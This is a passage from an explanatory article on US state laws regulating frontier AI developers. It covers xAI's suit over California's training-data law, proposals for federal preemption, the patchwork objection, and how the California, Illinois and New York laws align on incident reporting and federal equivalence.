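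Companies can also sue, as xAI did at the end of December 2025 when it challenged a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This objection applies less to the frontier laws because they let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

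In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state rules on AI development. The draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would also have overridden much state law. By December opinion in Congress seemed to have shifted, since none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

The case for preemption is that a developer can't sensibly train one version of a model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest large state in effect makes policy for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Frontier AI also raises national security questions, which are the federal government's responsibility. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Representative Ro Khanna of California told Mission Local that he doesn't regret opposing SB 1047 and would rather have a federal institute regulate the training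 methods behind the OpenAI incident.

Supporters of the state laws reply that Congress keeps failing to act. Bonta and other attorneys general urged Congress not to limit state enforcement, saying that they must be able to protect their residents in the meantime, according to a statement from the California Attorney General's Office. Anthropic gave a similar reason for endorsing SB 53, although it too would prefer a federal law.

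The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak against these three. They use nearly the same definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all the ordinary deadlines. The engrossed Illinois text also lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, provided the rule requires comparable audits. New York's office can approve federal rules as an alternative for incident reports. The complaint would be much stronger if a dozen more states each required their own audit. California and Illinois seem to see some merit in uniformity, since both laws stop cities in the state from regulating frontier developers.

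For now the state laws stand, and two of them are about to take effect. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, developers would no longer be legally required to publish frameworks and report incidents. States would not lose any power to hold back a model because of a test result, since none of these laws grants that power. Bonta's lawsuit might well survive, because a federal law that overrode only AI-specific statutes would leave nuisance and unfair competition law in place.
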